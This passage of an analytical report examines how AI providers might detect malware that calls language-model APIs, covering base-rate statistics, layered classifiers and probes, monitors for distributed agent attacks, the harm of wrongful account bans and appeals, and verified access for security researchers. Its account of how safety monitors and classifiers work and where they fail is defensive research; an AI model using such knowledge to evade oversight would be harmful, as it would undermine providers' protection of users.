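A provider can measure false positives by running a detector on a random sample of its accounts and having analysts examine the ones it flags. If the detector flags none of 3,000 legitimate accounts, its false positive rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. Researchers who build detectors for malware files regularly publish how often their detectors miss malware and how often they flag harmless files, because they can test on shared collections of both. No such public collection of API traffic seems to exist, and customers' privacy is a good reason for a provider not to release one.

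### Missing figures

No provider appears to have published a detection rate for runtime LLM malware, or how long such malware usually keeps its API key after its first call. OpenAI's misuse reports from 2026 mostly concern other kinds of abuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, covers scams, influence operations and one set of accounts that gathered information about people in the United States. One of its cases involves an API customer who ran a romance scam, probably from Cambodia, using a chatbot as the receptionist of a fake dating service. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) is about a fake research institute, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers two more influence operations.

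The available figures on timing come from other kinds of abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the campaign's earliest activity to the first week of July 2026. OpenAI announced the disruption on 30 September, so the campaign took at most about three months to find. Anthropic reports that criminals whom it links to the ShinyHunters group used a stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, but it doesn't report what ended the use. The thieves who took METR's key also went unnoticed for weeks. These cases involved heavy use, and a provider probably wouldn't notice two short prompts per victim any sooner. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they don't show how long detection typically takes.

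Unit 42 reports something close to a detection rate. All 12 samples it found on customers' computers set off an alert, and Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. But the researchers started with 405 files they already had, so malware that nobody had yet identified could not lower the rate. The figure also describes software on the victim's computer and doesn't measure what a provider would have noticed in its API traffic.

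A provider could publish how long it took to disable keys used by malware without revealing its detection methods. For each disabled key, it would need to give only the dates of the first malicious call and the shutdown, and whether the lead came from its own monitoring or from outside. These figures would still make detection look faster than it is, because they would leave out keys the provider has not yet found.

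## How reliable are the signals when combined?

Without published error rates, nobody outside the providers can say how well a detector of runtime LLM malware works. Outsiders can still calculate how accurate one would have to be, which depends mostly on how rare the malware is. When malware is rare, an API key can show several suspicious signals at once and still be much more likely to be legitimate than malicious.

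### Three signals on one key

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one malicious key for every four legitimate ones, which is a probability of 1 in 5. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratios of several signals multiply if the signals are independent, meaning that a key with one signal is just as likely as other keys to have another. This must be true among malicious keys and, separately, among legitimate ones.

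In an example with invented numbers, a provider has 2 million active keys, of which 200 are malicious, so the odds that a random key is malicious are about 1 to 10,000. One key's requests match a suspicious template, which has a likelihood ratio of 30. The key is also used on many unrelated networks (a ratio of 10), and its calls come at regular intervals (a ratio of 3). If the signals are independent, the ratios multiply to 900. This raises the odds to 900 to 10,000, a probability of about 8.3 percent, so about 11 in 12 keys with all three signals are legitimate.

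Counting keys gives the same answer. A detector that catches 90 percent of malicious keys and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of legitimate ones also has a likelihood ratio of 900. It finds 180 of the 200 malicious keys and raises about 2,000 false alarms, so 180 of 2,180 flagged keys are malicious. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection of phishing websites for testing detectors, gives the general formula. *PhreshPhish* (2025) writes precision as

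precision = R × r / (R × r + F × (1 − r)),

where R is the share of malicious keys that the detector catches, r is the base rate and F is the false positive rate. Raising R hardly helps here. Even if the detector caught all 200 malicious keys, its precision would only be about 9 percent. Cutting F to a tenth would raise it to 47 percent.

| Malicious keys among 2 million | Precision if F is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
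|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 200 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 2,000 | 47% | 90% | 99% |

If 200 keys are malicious, a precision of 90 percent allows only 20 false alarms among almost 2 million legitimate keys, a false positive rate near 1 in 100,000. To confirm such a rate, a provider would have to test about 300,000 legitimate keys without a single false alarm, a hundred times as many as for a rate of 1 in 1,000. The provider also doesn't know how many keys are actually malicious, so it can't tell which row of the table applies until it has investigated some of the keys it flagged.

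### Signals with a common cause

The combined ratio of 900 is probably too high, because use on many networks and regular timing are not independent. Both tend to occur when a program runs on many people's machines. Installed programs, recipe apps and malware alike, often have a timer, for example to refresh their data.

Suppose 500 of every 1,000 malicious keys and 50 of every 1,000 legitimate ones are used on many networks, a ratio of 10. Suppose also that 600 of every 1,000 malicious keys and 200 of every 1,000 legitimate ones show regular timing, a ratio of 3. If the two signals were independent, 300 of every 1,000 malicious keys and 10 of every 1,000 legitimate ones would have both, a ratio of 30. But if half of the 50 legitimate keys used on many networks belong to programs with timers, 25 legitimate keys have both signals, and the ratio drops to 12. Multiplying by the template signal's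 ratio of 30 then gives 360 instead of 900, which lowers the probability that a key with all three signals is malicious from 8.3 to about 3.5 percent.

Dependence between two signals can also make them stronger evidence together than multiplying their individual strengths would suggest. For example, a model seldom refuses a routine scheduled job, so legitimate API keys show both regular timing and refusals less often than they would if the two signals were independent. Simple malware that runs on a timer may show both for weeks.

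The provider can avoid the multiplication by counting how many keys show the whole combination of signals. This is fairly easy for legitimate keys, because nearly all keys are legitimate, so a count over all traffic is close enough. It is much harder for malicious keys, because the provider knows of few.

The absence of a signal is also evidence. With the same invented numbers, 400 of every 1,000 malicious keys and 800 of every 1,000 legitimate ones have irregular timing, so irregular timing halves the odds that a key is malicious. A detector that raises a key's score for each signal present but never lowers it for those absent will overestimate the risk from busy customers who show a few of the signals.

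Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how much the method of combination matters. The study simulated a large company's computer network, with 26 types of attack hidden among harmless activity that resembled them. One method, called noisy-OR, gives each signal a weight w between 0 and 1 and updates a running risk r to

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each produce a risk of 0.75, and a third raises it to 0.875, even if all three have the same cause. With a mild discount for rules that fire often, this method found 62 percent of the attacks and raised 290 false alarms a day. With a much steeper discount, which cuts the weight of a rule that fires 90 times a day to a tenth, it found the same share of attacks with 30 false alarms a day. The discount prevents common signals from adding up to an alarm, but it doesn't directly correct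 for dependence between signals.

### Axelsson's argument and what followed

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explains the problem of rare attacks using the example of a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive. Most people guess a much higher figure because they don't account for how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

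Axelsson then imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, would account for 2 records in every 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises attacks. He also doubted that people would keep responding to a detector that was wrong half the time. Computer security had no research on this, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would already have lost faith in it.

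Axelsson compared published results with his requirement and found that several detectors raised between ten and a thousand times too many false alarms. Some detectors that looked for patterns of known attacks (signatures) came close to meeting the requirement, but those that flagged unusual behaviour were much further from it.

Researchers since then have mostly worked around the problem. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* assumes the same low share of attackers among users and proposes waiting before responding, rather than acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Waiting gives a provider more evidence about a key and works well against false alarms that happen by chance. It helps much less when a legitimate program resembles malware because of how it is designed. A phone-testing tool that looks suspicious this week will look just as suspicious next week, so the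 second alarm adds almost no new evidence.

Another response is to judge detectors by what they find within a fixed number of false alarms. In Canale's simulation, simple signatures found 73 percent of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they found 1 percent. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse as computers produced more data. In the simulation, the share of attacks found within the limit halved when the network became ten times as large, which supports his expectation.

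Some studies still report results in ways that hide how many alerts are false. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) tested detectors for malware that mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines. On one dataset, several models scored about 0.97 on a common summary measure that weights harmless and malicious events by their numbers, but only 43 percent of the events they flagged were attacks. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, criticizes papers that report a detection rate of 99 percent without the false alarm rate at a realistic base rate. It also recommends plotting detection rate against precision instead of the more usual false positive rate, where 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are almost the same point on the axis.

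*PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows that detectors for prompt injection, which is instructions to a model hidden in a document or web page, become less precise as attacks become rarer. The best detector's precision was 89 percent when attacks made up 10 percent of the traffic, 43 percent when they made up 1 percent, and 7 percent when they made up 0.1 percent. All three figures correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 75. If 1 item in 10,000 were an attack, the detector's precision would be below 1 percent.

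### Cheap checks first, people last

A provider with 2 million keys can run a check that takes little compute on all of them, run one that takes more compute on the keys the first check flags, and have people review those that still look suspicious. It can't have analysts, or even a capable language model, study every key.

In the same invented example, the first check, which takes little compute, might select 5 percent of legitimate keys and 95 percent of malicious ones. That leaves about 100,000 legitimate keys and 190 malicious ones. A language model then reads a sample of each remaining key's requests and keeps 1 percent of the legitimate keys and 95 percent of the malicious ones. Analysts receive about 1,000 legitimate keys and 180 malicious ones. At 20 minutes per key, one person would need about ten working weeks to review them. The share of keys that are malicious rises from 1 in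 10,000 to about 1 in 500 after the first stage and about 1 in 7 after the second.

Each stage also misses some malicious keys for good, because nobody rechecks a key that the first check has cleared. The language model's 1 percent error rate has to hold for the 5 percent of legitimate keys that already looked suspicious, which are the keys it is most likely to misjudge.

Anthropic has published figures for a layered system on real traffic, although the system looks for dangerous questions about weapons, not malware. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which increased refusals by 0.38 percent in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version also added 23 percent to computing costs, and describes its successor. The successor's first stage is a probe that runs while the model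 writes an answer. The probe reads activity that the model produces anyway, so it needs almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a small language model trained for the task, and the system then combines the two scores.

In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system flagged 1 in 2,000 queries for refusal. It uses 3.5 percent as much computation as the previous generation. In about 198,000 attempts to defeat it, testers found one serious weakness, a lower rate than for any of the earlier designs in the comparison.

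Part of the improvement comes from combining detectors that make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with the small language model's than two language models' scores agreed with each other. Pairing the probe with the small model also worked better than pairing the two language models. A provider looking for malware therefore has reason to add an identity signal to a content signal before adding a second classifier that reads the same text.

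Malicious coding requests are harder to separate from legitimate ones than questions about weapons are. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect cyber misuse. The selected probe caught about 91 percent of short attack prompts. It wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7 percent of harmless questions about security, such as a request to explain a past breach. It therefore flagged attacks about 130 times as often as ordinary coding prompts but only about 14 times as often as harmless security questions, so a flag is much weaker evidence of misuse when the customer is a security company than when it is a shop.

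Kramár and colleagues also tried sending the cases their probe was uncertain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8 percent of prompts sent on, the probe and Gemini together made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. This cost about a fiftieth as much as sending every prompt to Gemini. When they set the probe's threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because ordinary prompts are far more common.

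A language model can also make the last automatic decision before people see an alarm, but this is riskier. In Canale's simulation, a model removed 90 percent of the false alarms it reviewed, but it also dismissed so many real alarms that 31 to 44 percent of the attacks it reviewed disappeared from the analysts' queue. The results improved when a fixed rule sent the highest-risk alarms straight to analysts and the model could close the others only with high confidence. That system found 61 percent of the attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. These figures are close to best-case because the simulated network recorded everything a detector could use. On a set of real login records, Canale's detectors found the activity of authorised attackers within the budget only once.

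OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar layers for cyber misuse. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns the topic, and a reasoning model then judges the ones that do. Accounts that exceed certain thresholds may get a deeper automated review, and a person reviews some of them.

### A request, a key or a group of accounts

These classifiers mostly assess one prompt or conversation at a time, so their error rates don't apply to whole API keys. At Anthropic's rate of 1 in 2,000, a customer that sends 10,000 requests a month would have about five flagged. If every request were equally likely to be flagged, more than 99 percent of such customers would have at least one flag. A detector that marked every key with a flagged request as suspicious would therefore mark nearly all the provider's large customers. It could still miss PROMPTSTEAL, whose individual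 prompts look like an administrator's.

A detector for keys therefore has to compare the number and kind of flagged requests with what is normal for a customer of that size and type. Its false positive rate also needs a time period. Even at one false alarm per 100,000 keys, a detector that judges 2 million keys every day raises 20 false alarms a day. If each involves a different key, that makes 600 wrongly flagged keys in a month, three times the number of malicious keys in the example. Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem and left it open, having assumed that ten log records made one event.

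A single key can also cover too many users to be judged as a unit. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that OpenAI applies its thresholds to an entire organisation's traffic unless the organisation labels each end user with a safety identifier. The labels let OpenAI attribute suspicious requests to one of an app's thousands of users. Malware is unlikely to supply accurate labels, so a provider would have to use the network address as a rough substitute. This works reasonably well for separate home connections but badly for a relay.

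In other cases a key is too small a unit because the misuse is spread over many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for such misuse. It gives each request a suspicion score and uses an embedding to place the request in the cluster of earlier requests it most resembles. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests. When their scores add up to more than a threshold, or a new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the related requests from the different accounts together. Several moderate scores can therefore lead to a review that none would have caused alone.

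The monitor detected attacks about 30 percent earlier than one that analyzed each conversation separately, with negligible delay for about 99 percent of traffic. But the researchers mixed the attacks with only 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations, and the advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. A provider with one malicious key in 10,000 would be well outside the range they tested. The attacks were also attempts to solve hacking exercises with AI agents, and such attempts leave much more text to compare than HONESTCUE's short requests.

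Grouping accounts helps the provider when the groups are correct. If the 200 malicious keys belong to ten operators with 20 keys each, a provider that has linked each operator's keys needs to recognise only one key per operator. But a group based on a popular coding tool's standard prompt may contain thousands of unrelated customers, and one wrong judgement affects all of them.

### Few examples and changing customers

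To estimate a likelihood ratio, a provider needs examples of malicious keys, and very few exist. The 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied can't serve as examples, because the study doesn't show which of them, if any, ran malware that calls a model. Suppose a provider has confirmed ten malicious keys and six of them show a certain signal. The true share of malicious keys that show it could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent, so the likelihood ratio is uncertain by a factor of more than three, even if the provider knows exactly what share of legitimate keys show the signal. There may be only one or two examples of malicious keys that show a particular combination of three signals.

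A provider can get around part of this shortage by setting its threshold from legitimate traffic alone. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* describes a way to do this for attempts to copy a model, basing the threshold on how much windows of trusted traffic normally differ from one another. The detector had almost no false alarms in tests with 14 pairings of attackers and normal traffic. But an alarm shows only that traffic differs from what came before, which is also true of a new customer with an unusual product.

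The choice of legitimate examples matters as much as the number of malicious ones. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that a standard probe flagged 98 percent of harmless texts that resembled attacks. After the researchers added such texts to the training data, their version flagged 11 percent. The improvement was largest in applications included in the training data, and in new applications the added texts meant that the probe detected somewhat fewer attacks. A provider could collect legitimate traffic that resembles malware's from inventory tools, phone-testing services and small apps with a built-in key. Randomly chosen legitimate keys would be much less useful for training, because most of them produce traffic that looks nothing like malware's.

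Even a well-trained detector can fail when legitimate software changes. Canale tested a neural network that reads program files as raw bytes. It separated malware from harmless programs almost perfectly until the test included harmless programs built with a set of Microsoft tools missing from its training data. The network gave 18 percent of these programs a malware score above 0.999. A second model, which used features of the files' structure, continued to work. The first had apparently learned to recognise familiar harmless programs and treated unfamiliar ones as malware.

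AI agents could have the same effect on a detector of malicious keys. In the earlier example, 25 of every 1,000 legitimate keys were in use on many networks with regular timing. If small developers start selling desktop agents with a built-in key and a timer, that number could rise to 100. The joint ratio would then fall from 12 to 3, and a key with all three signals would have a 0.9 percent chance of being malicious instead of 3.5 percent, even though the malware had not changed.

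The provider can notice this by recounting every few weeks how many keys show the combination, which requires no labelled examples. It shouldn't simply raise the threshold whenever the count goes up, though, because the new keys may include a growing botnet. Similarly, Axelsson noted that if a detector learns what is normal, an attacker can gradually teach it to accept malicious activity.

### A match with a known sample

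The calculation is very different when a provider has a copy of the malware. If the sample contains an API key, no other customer will have the same key by coincidence. The provider could still be wrong if the sample is harmless or the key was stolen, but these risks don't grow with its number of customers.

Matching a long, distinctive prompt from a known sample works almost as well. Suppose 20 malicious keys send the prompt, and so do five keys that belong to analysts running the malware. The precision is 80 percent however many customers the provider has, because the false alarms come only from the few people who handle the malware. In this sense a match avoids the base-rate problem. If the provider grows from 2 million to 4 million legitimate keys, the detector with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent raises about 4,000 false alarms instead of 2,000, while the number of analysts with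 a copy of the sample stays about the same.

The prompt has to be distinctive, because a request like HONESTCUE's for a program that prints a greeting would match thousands of beginners' exercises. Matching also finds only malware that someone has already discovered. Even a detector that combines many signals can miss most attacks of unfamiliar types. Canale's complete system found 61 percent of attacks overall but only 17 percent of those whose types had played no part in its tuning.

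One confirmed key can still make the weaker signals useful. Suppose several other accounts share a payment card with that key's account, and the provider knows from experience that one in five accounts linked this way is malicious. Before the provider looks at its traffic, the odds that such an account is malicious are 1 to 4. If its key is also used on many networks with regular timing, and the joint ratio of 12 also holds among linked accounts, the odds rise to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 percent. For a key chosen at random from the provider's 2 million, the same two signals give a probability of about 0.1 percent.

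## What does a wrongful cut-off cost, and which response fits which suspicion?

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a key that showed three suspicious signals had an 8.3 percent chance of being malicious. Banning every such key would mostly cut off legitimate customers, while ignoring them all would leave some infected machines connected. To choose a response, the provider has to compare the harm from each mistake.

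### Who loses when the key was legitimate

When a provider disables a legitimate key, the developer's application and its users immediately lose access to the model. Nobody suspects the users of anything, yet most of them have no account with the provider and can't appeal.

Anthropic cut off the financial technology company Belo for 15 hours in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that more than 60 accounts stopped working and that employees lost integrations and conversation histories they used daily. Anthropic's notice mentioned a breach of its usage policy without naming a rule, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. The only apparent explanation afterwards was a false positive. Anthropic suspended employees' accounts in this case, but disabling an application's API key would disrupt the application's users just as much.

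Security researchers are at particular risk because their ordinary work resembles an attack. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) describes a researcher who used OpenAI's tools to reverse-engineer his own Samsung television (work out how its software functions from the finished product). OpenAI closed his account for "cyber abuse" on 23 October 2026, cutting off his access to about $500 in credit. It restored the account 11 days later and apologised. *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* (Puri, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its blocks on reverse engineering accidental. Malware analysts do the same kind of work on more alarming software.

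A detector can also flag people who only handle documents about security. In the forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter says they were banned because they had pasted the CVs of candidates for offensive security jobs into ChatGPT. OpenAI rejected the appeal. The recruiter's explanation is unconfirmed, but such CVs would contain many of the same terms as an attacker's prompts.

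The owner of a stolen key is already a victim when the provider intervenes. Disabling the key stops the thief from running up the bill but also breaks the owner's application. Closing the whole account does more damage and adds little protection if the thief has only the one key. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google's checks for hijacking, which are meant to protect owners, led it to wrongly suspend a developer's entire account. Google said the error had nothing to do with his use of AI. He got the account back within a day, but millions of people had seen his post and a Google DeepMind employee had promised to help.

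### What a missed case costs

Malware that stays connected can do serious damage quickly. PROMPTSTEAL needs only two answers from the model, and the PromptLock prototype finished within minutes. If a key is inside malware on 500 laptops, every hour of delay in cutting it off may expose more people's files.

When deciding whether to cut off a key, the provider should count only the harm that doing so would prevent. PROMPTSPY's remote control, for example, works without Gemini. Cutting off its key might make the malware easier to close, but the attacker could still control any phone on which it was running.

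### The threshold

Let p be the probability that a key is malicious, C_wrong the cost of acting against a legitimate key, and C_miss the cost of leaving a malicious one alone. If the provider acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is better when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_wrong,

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

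If a wrongful ban does nine times as much harm as a miss, the threshold for a ban is 9 / 10, or 90 percent. If briefly slowing down a legitimate customer does a twentieth as much harm as a miss, the threshold for a slowdown is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8 percent. The key at 8.3 percent therefore merits a slowdown while someone reviews it, but not a ban.

| Response | Invented cost if wrong (a miss costs 1) | Threshold |
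|---|---|---|
| Brief slowdown | 0.05 | 4.8% |
| Demand for verification | 0.25 | 20% |
| Revoking one key | 1 | 50% |
| Banning the account | 9 | 90% |

The detector in the earlier example flagged about 2,000 legitimate keys and 180 malicious ones. With these harm values, banning them all would cause 18,000 units of harm and prevent 180, while slowing them all would cause 100 units and prevent at most 180.

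The rule assumes that the response stops all the harm. If a slowdown stops only half of it, C_miss has to be halved as well, and the threshold rises to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9.1 percent. The key at 8.3 percent then falls just below the threshold. If the signals have a common cause, the key's probability of being malicious is only about 3.5 percent, which is below even the original threshold of 4.8 percent. Because these numbers are so rough, a provider should treat a threshold as a guide to which keys need review first.

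Review can turn a weak suspicion into a case for a ban. To raise the probability that the key is malicious from 8.3 to 90 percent, an analyst would need to find evidence about 100 times as common among malicious keys as among legitimate ones. A match with a prompt from a known malware sample could be that strong, unlike a new account or an unusual client.

The harm from a wrongful cut-off also depends on the customer. A hobbyist whose weekend project stops working loses less than a hospital that uses the model to draft discharge letters. A provider has reason to be more careful with the hospital's account, but a thief who steals the hospital's key benefits from the same caution. The provider can reduce this problem by treating requests from the hospital's usual servers differently from requests from somewhere new.

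### From one refusal to linked bans

A provider has many options short of a ban. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings and limits on access alongside termination, and it includes the severity of the violation and any earlier violations among the factors in the decision. Sharma reports that Google told developers it normally warns people who misuse Gemini and then disables only that service.

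**Refusing one request** leaves a legitimate customer without one answer, or with one failed job if the application can't handle a refusal. It can stop simple malware, because a program that expects commands or source code can't run a refusal. But the same prompt may succeed on the next attempt. OpenAI sometimes sends a suspicious request to a fallback model instead. This helps when the work needs a very capable model, but almost any model can write PROMPTSTEAL's command for copying documents.

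**Slowing the key** gives analysts time, though how much depends on the malware. A one-minute delay before each of the PromptLock prototype's 17 calls would add 17 minutes to a three-minute attack. NIK C2 waits at most 60 seconds for an answer, so a slightly longer delay would make it time out. The same delay would hardly affect malware that calls once an hour. Among legitimate applications, a minute's delay wouldn't matter to a nightly report but would make a customer service chatbot useless. If the provider mainly suspects that the key was stolen, it can delay only the calls from new locations, not those from the owner's servers.

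**Asking for verification** doesn't stop malware before the deadline unless the provider suspends service in the meantime. A legitimate business can usually answer, but it may miss a request that arrives on a Saturday or goes to a former employee's address. Verification also fails when the key is stolen, because the real owner passes the identity check and the thief's calls continue under an account that now looks more trustworthy.

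**Contacting the owner** works better in that situation, because the owner can say whether the calls from Brazil are its own. A legitimate developer with an odd application loses only the time it takes to explain. But if the attacker opened the account, the message alerts the attacker, who can then move the malware to another key. The provider could therefore contact long-standing customers first and investigate new accounts quietly.

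**Revoking one key** cuts off every copy of the malware that uses it, at least until the operator supplies another. A wrongly suspected company that keeps its key on a server can install a new one within minutes. The developer of a phone app with a built-in key has to publish an update and wait for each user to install it, so revocation could break the app for days. The owner of a stolen key has to replace it anyway, but would much prefer some notice.

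**Suspending the account** also disables the operator's spare keys on that account and blocks access to any material stored there, such as SesameOp's commands. For a legitimate company, it can stop unrelated applications and employees' work, as happened at Belo. The provider therefore needs to be confident that the account holder is malicious, as well as the calls. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that a key's calls come from malware and, if they do, a 60 percent chance that the account holder is the attacker rather than someone whose key was stolen. The chance that the account holder is malicious is then 57 percent. Under the thresholds in the table, the provider should revoke the key and leave the account open. A person should make decisions this serious, and data protection law may require it.

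**Banning linked accounts** is the only one of these measures that deals with an operator who has dozens of accounts ready, but a misleading link can get legitimate accounts banned too. If an agency pays for 30 clients' accounts with one card and one client's website gets infected, banning every account on that card would cut off the other 29 clients. The provider should check for a second connection, such as the same malicious prompt, before extending a ban.

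### What appeals can't measure

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. All three numbers were much lower in the previous six months.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
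| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic's detectors may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at recognising them. One faulty rule that banned many people at once could also have caused much of the increase. The totals cover all kinds of accounts and don't separate bans by reason. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* includes among the reasons opening an account from an unsupported location, which has little to do with malware.

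Even a breakdown by reason wouldn't reveal the error rate, because only about 3.5 percent of the banned accounts appealed. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts, 200 of them wrongly. Only 20 of the wrongly banned users appeal, along with 80 attackers, and the reviewers recognise 10 of the 20 mistakes. The provider reports 100 appeals and 10 reversals. It would report the same figures if it had banned only 10 of the 1,000 accounts wrongly, all 10 of those users had appealed along with 90 attackers, and the reviewers had caught every mistake.

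People don't always appeal when they are cut off. Someone with a free account can open another, and a developer in a hurry may switch providers. Companies that depend on their accounts have more reason to persist, so the share of successful appeals could be quite different for API customers.

Reviewers can also uphold a wrongful ban. In the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, rvarella complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug had closed accounts. The reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts, but not that rvarella's was one of them.

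Other reversals happen without an appeal. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026) records that on 5 June 2026 OpenAI announced it had incorrectly suspended some accounts and was restoring them. OpenAI gave no cause, so the error may not have come from a misuse detector. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, vrbarros reported a suspension from Google's coding tools, and a reply on the forum announced an automatic unban of all affected accounts. A count of successful appeals could easily omit such corrections.

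Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. The European Commission reports that online platforms in the EU reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. Many of those decisions concerned posts rather than accounts, so a reversal rate higher than Anthropic's doesn't show that the platforms are less accurate. Definitions and coverage differ too. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI counts some warnings as suspensions, and the report doesn't cover the API.

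A provider could estimate the share of wrongful bans much better by having analysts recheck a random sample without seeing the original reason for each ban. Finding 40 mistakes among 400 bans would suggest that about 10 percent of all bans are wrong, give or take 3 percentage points. That figure would show how much harm the bans do, though it still isn't the false positive rate.

### Verified access for security work

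OpenAI and Anthropic let security professionals identify themselves in advance, so that the models refuse fewer of their requests. OpenAI started its programme, now called Daybreak, in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). It has a Blue tier for defensive work, such as malware analysis and incident response, and a Red tier for authorised attack testing and vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for Blue, which on its own does not reduce the refusals they get on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

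Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access is open to organisations and individuals and covers analysing malware and validating vulnerabilities. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission, and Specialized Access is for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government.

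Both programmes leave people out. An independent penetration tester can't get either company's attack-testing tier as an individual. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered as a business for at least a year to get Anthropic's Red Team Access. OpenAI also removed Blue access from some approved individuals after finding an error in its own verification process, then asked them to reapply.

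The programmes are less useful than they might seem against malware that calls an LLM while it runs. A sample run in an analyst's sandbox normally calls the API with the key it contains, not through the analyst's verified account, so the provider can't tell from the call that the analyst has passed an identity check. To recognise these calls, the provider would have to ask analysts to register their sandbox addresses or replace the sample's key with their own.

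Many of the legitimate applications that most resemble malware don't qualify either. A phone-testing service or an inventory tool isn't necessarily a security product, and its developer may not know that its requests look suspicious. Even for security products, OpenAI excludes customer-facing traffic from Daybreak. Anthropic requires separate approval for each product and doesn't yet accept products whose customers can prompt the model. The researcher with the television could perhaps have applied for a lower tier, but only if he had expected trouble. Even with approval, he could have lost his account, because both companies' ordinary rules still apply.

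A verified account is also more useful to a thief, since its requests meet fewer refusals. Anthropic makes API keys for Defense Access expire within seven days and will stop accepting them from 15 December 2026. The higher tiers already require customers to disable keys and authenticate another way. OpenAI accepts API calls to its specialised model GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. A stolen key built into malware would therefore stop working within a week under Anthropic's rule and wouldn't work from most victims' machines under OpenAI's. Neither measure would stop malware like QUIETVAULT, which works through the owner's own tool on the owner's usual computer.

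### Cutting off at once or watching longer

A provider that is sure a key is malicious doesn't have to leave it active to find more victims and learn who runs the malware. Infected machines may keep calling after the provider revokes the key, and the rejected requests still arrive with their network addresses. If the provider records these requests, it can count the infected machines without supplying any more commands. It also has any records it kept of earlier calls.

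A cut-off can reveal more of the operation. If the operator switches to a new key, the provider can use the infected machines' IP addresses to find the account that the new key belongs to. The provider will miss malware that switches to another company's model.

The case for watching is stronger when the provider is close to identifying several accounts. Suppose an operator has ten keys and the provider has found three. If the provider revokes those three now, the malware may be working again tomorrow. If it can find the other seven within two days and revoke all ten together, the operator might need a week to replace them. Waiting is reasonable when the malware does its harm slowly, but not with PROMPTSTEAL, because each new victim may lose documents within minutes and a later shutdown won't get them back.

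The provider would also knowingly supply commands to use against those victims. It can avoid this by refusing the harmful requests but leaving the account open, so it can still see new payments, logins and keys. The operator may mistake the refusals for the model's normal behaviour, at least briefly. Full service is easier to justify when there are no real victims, for instance when a developer is still testing malware like PROMPTFLUX on their own machine.

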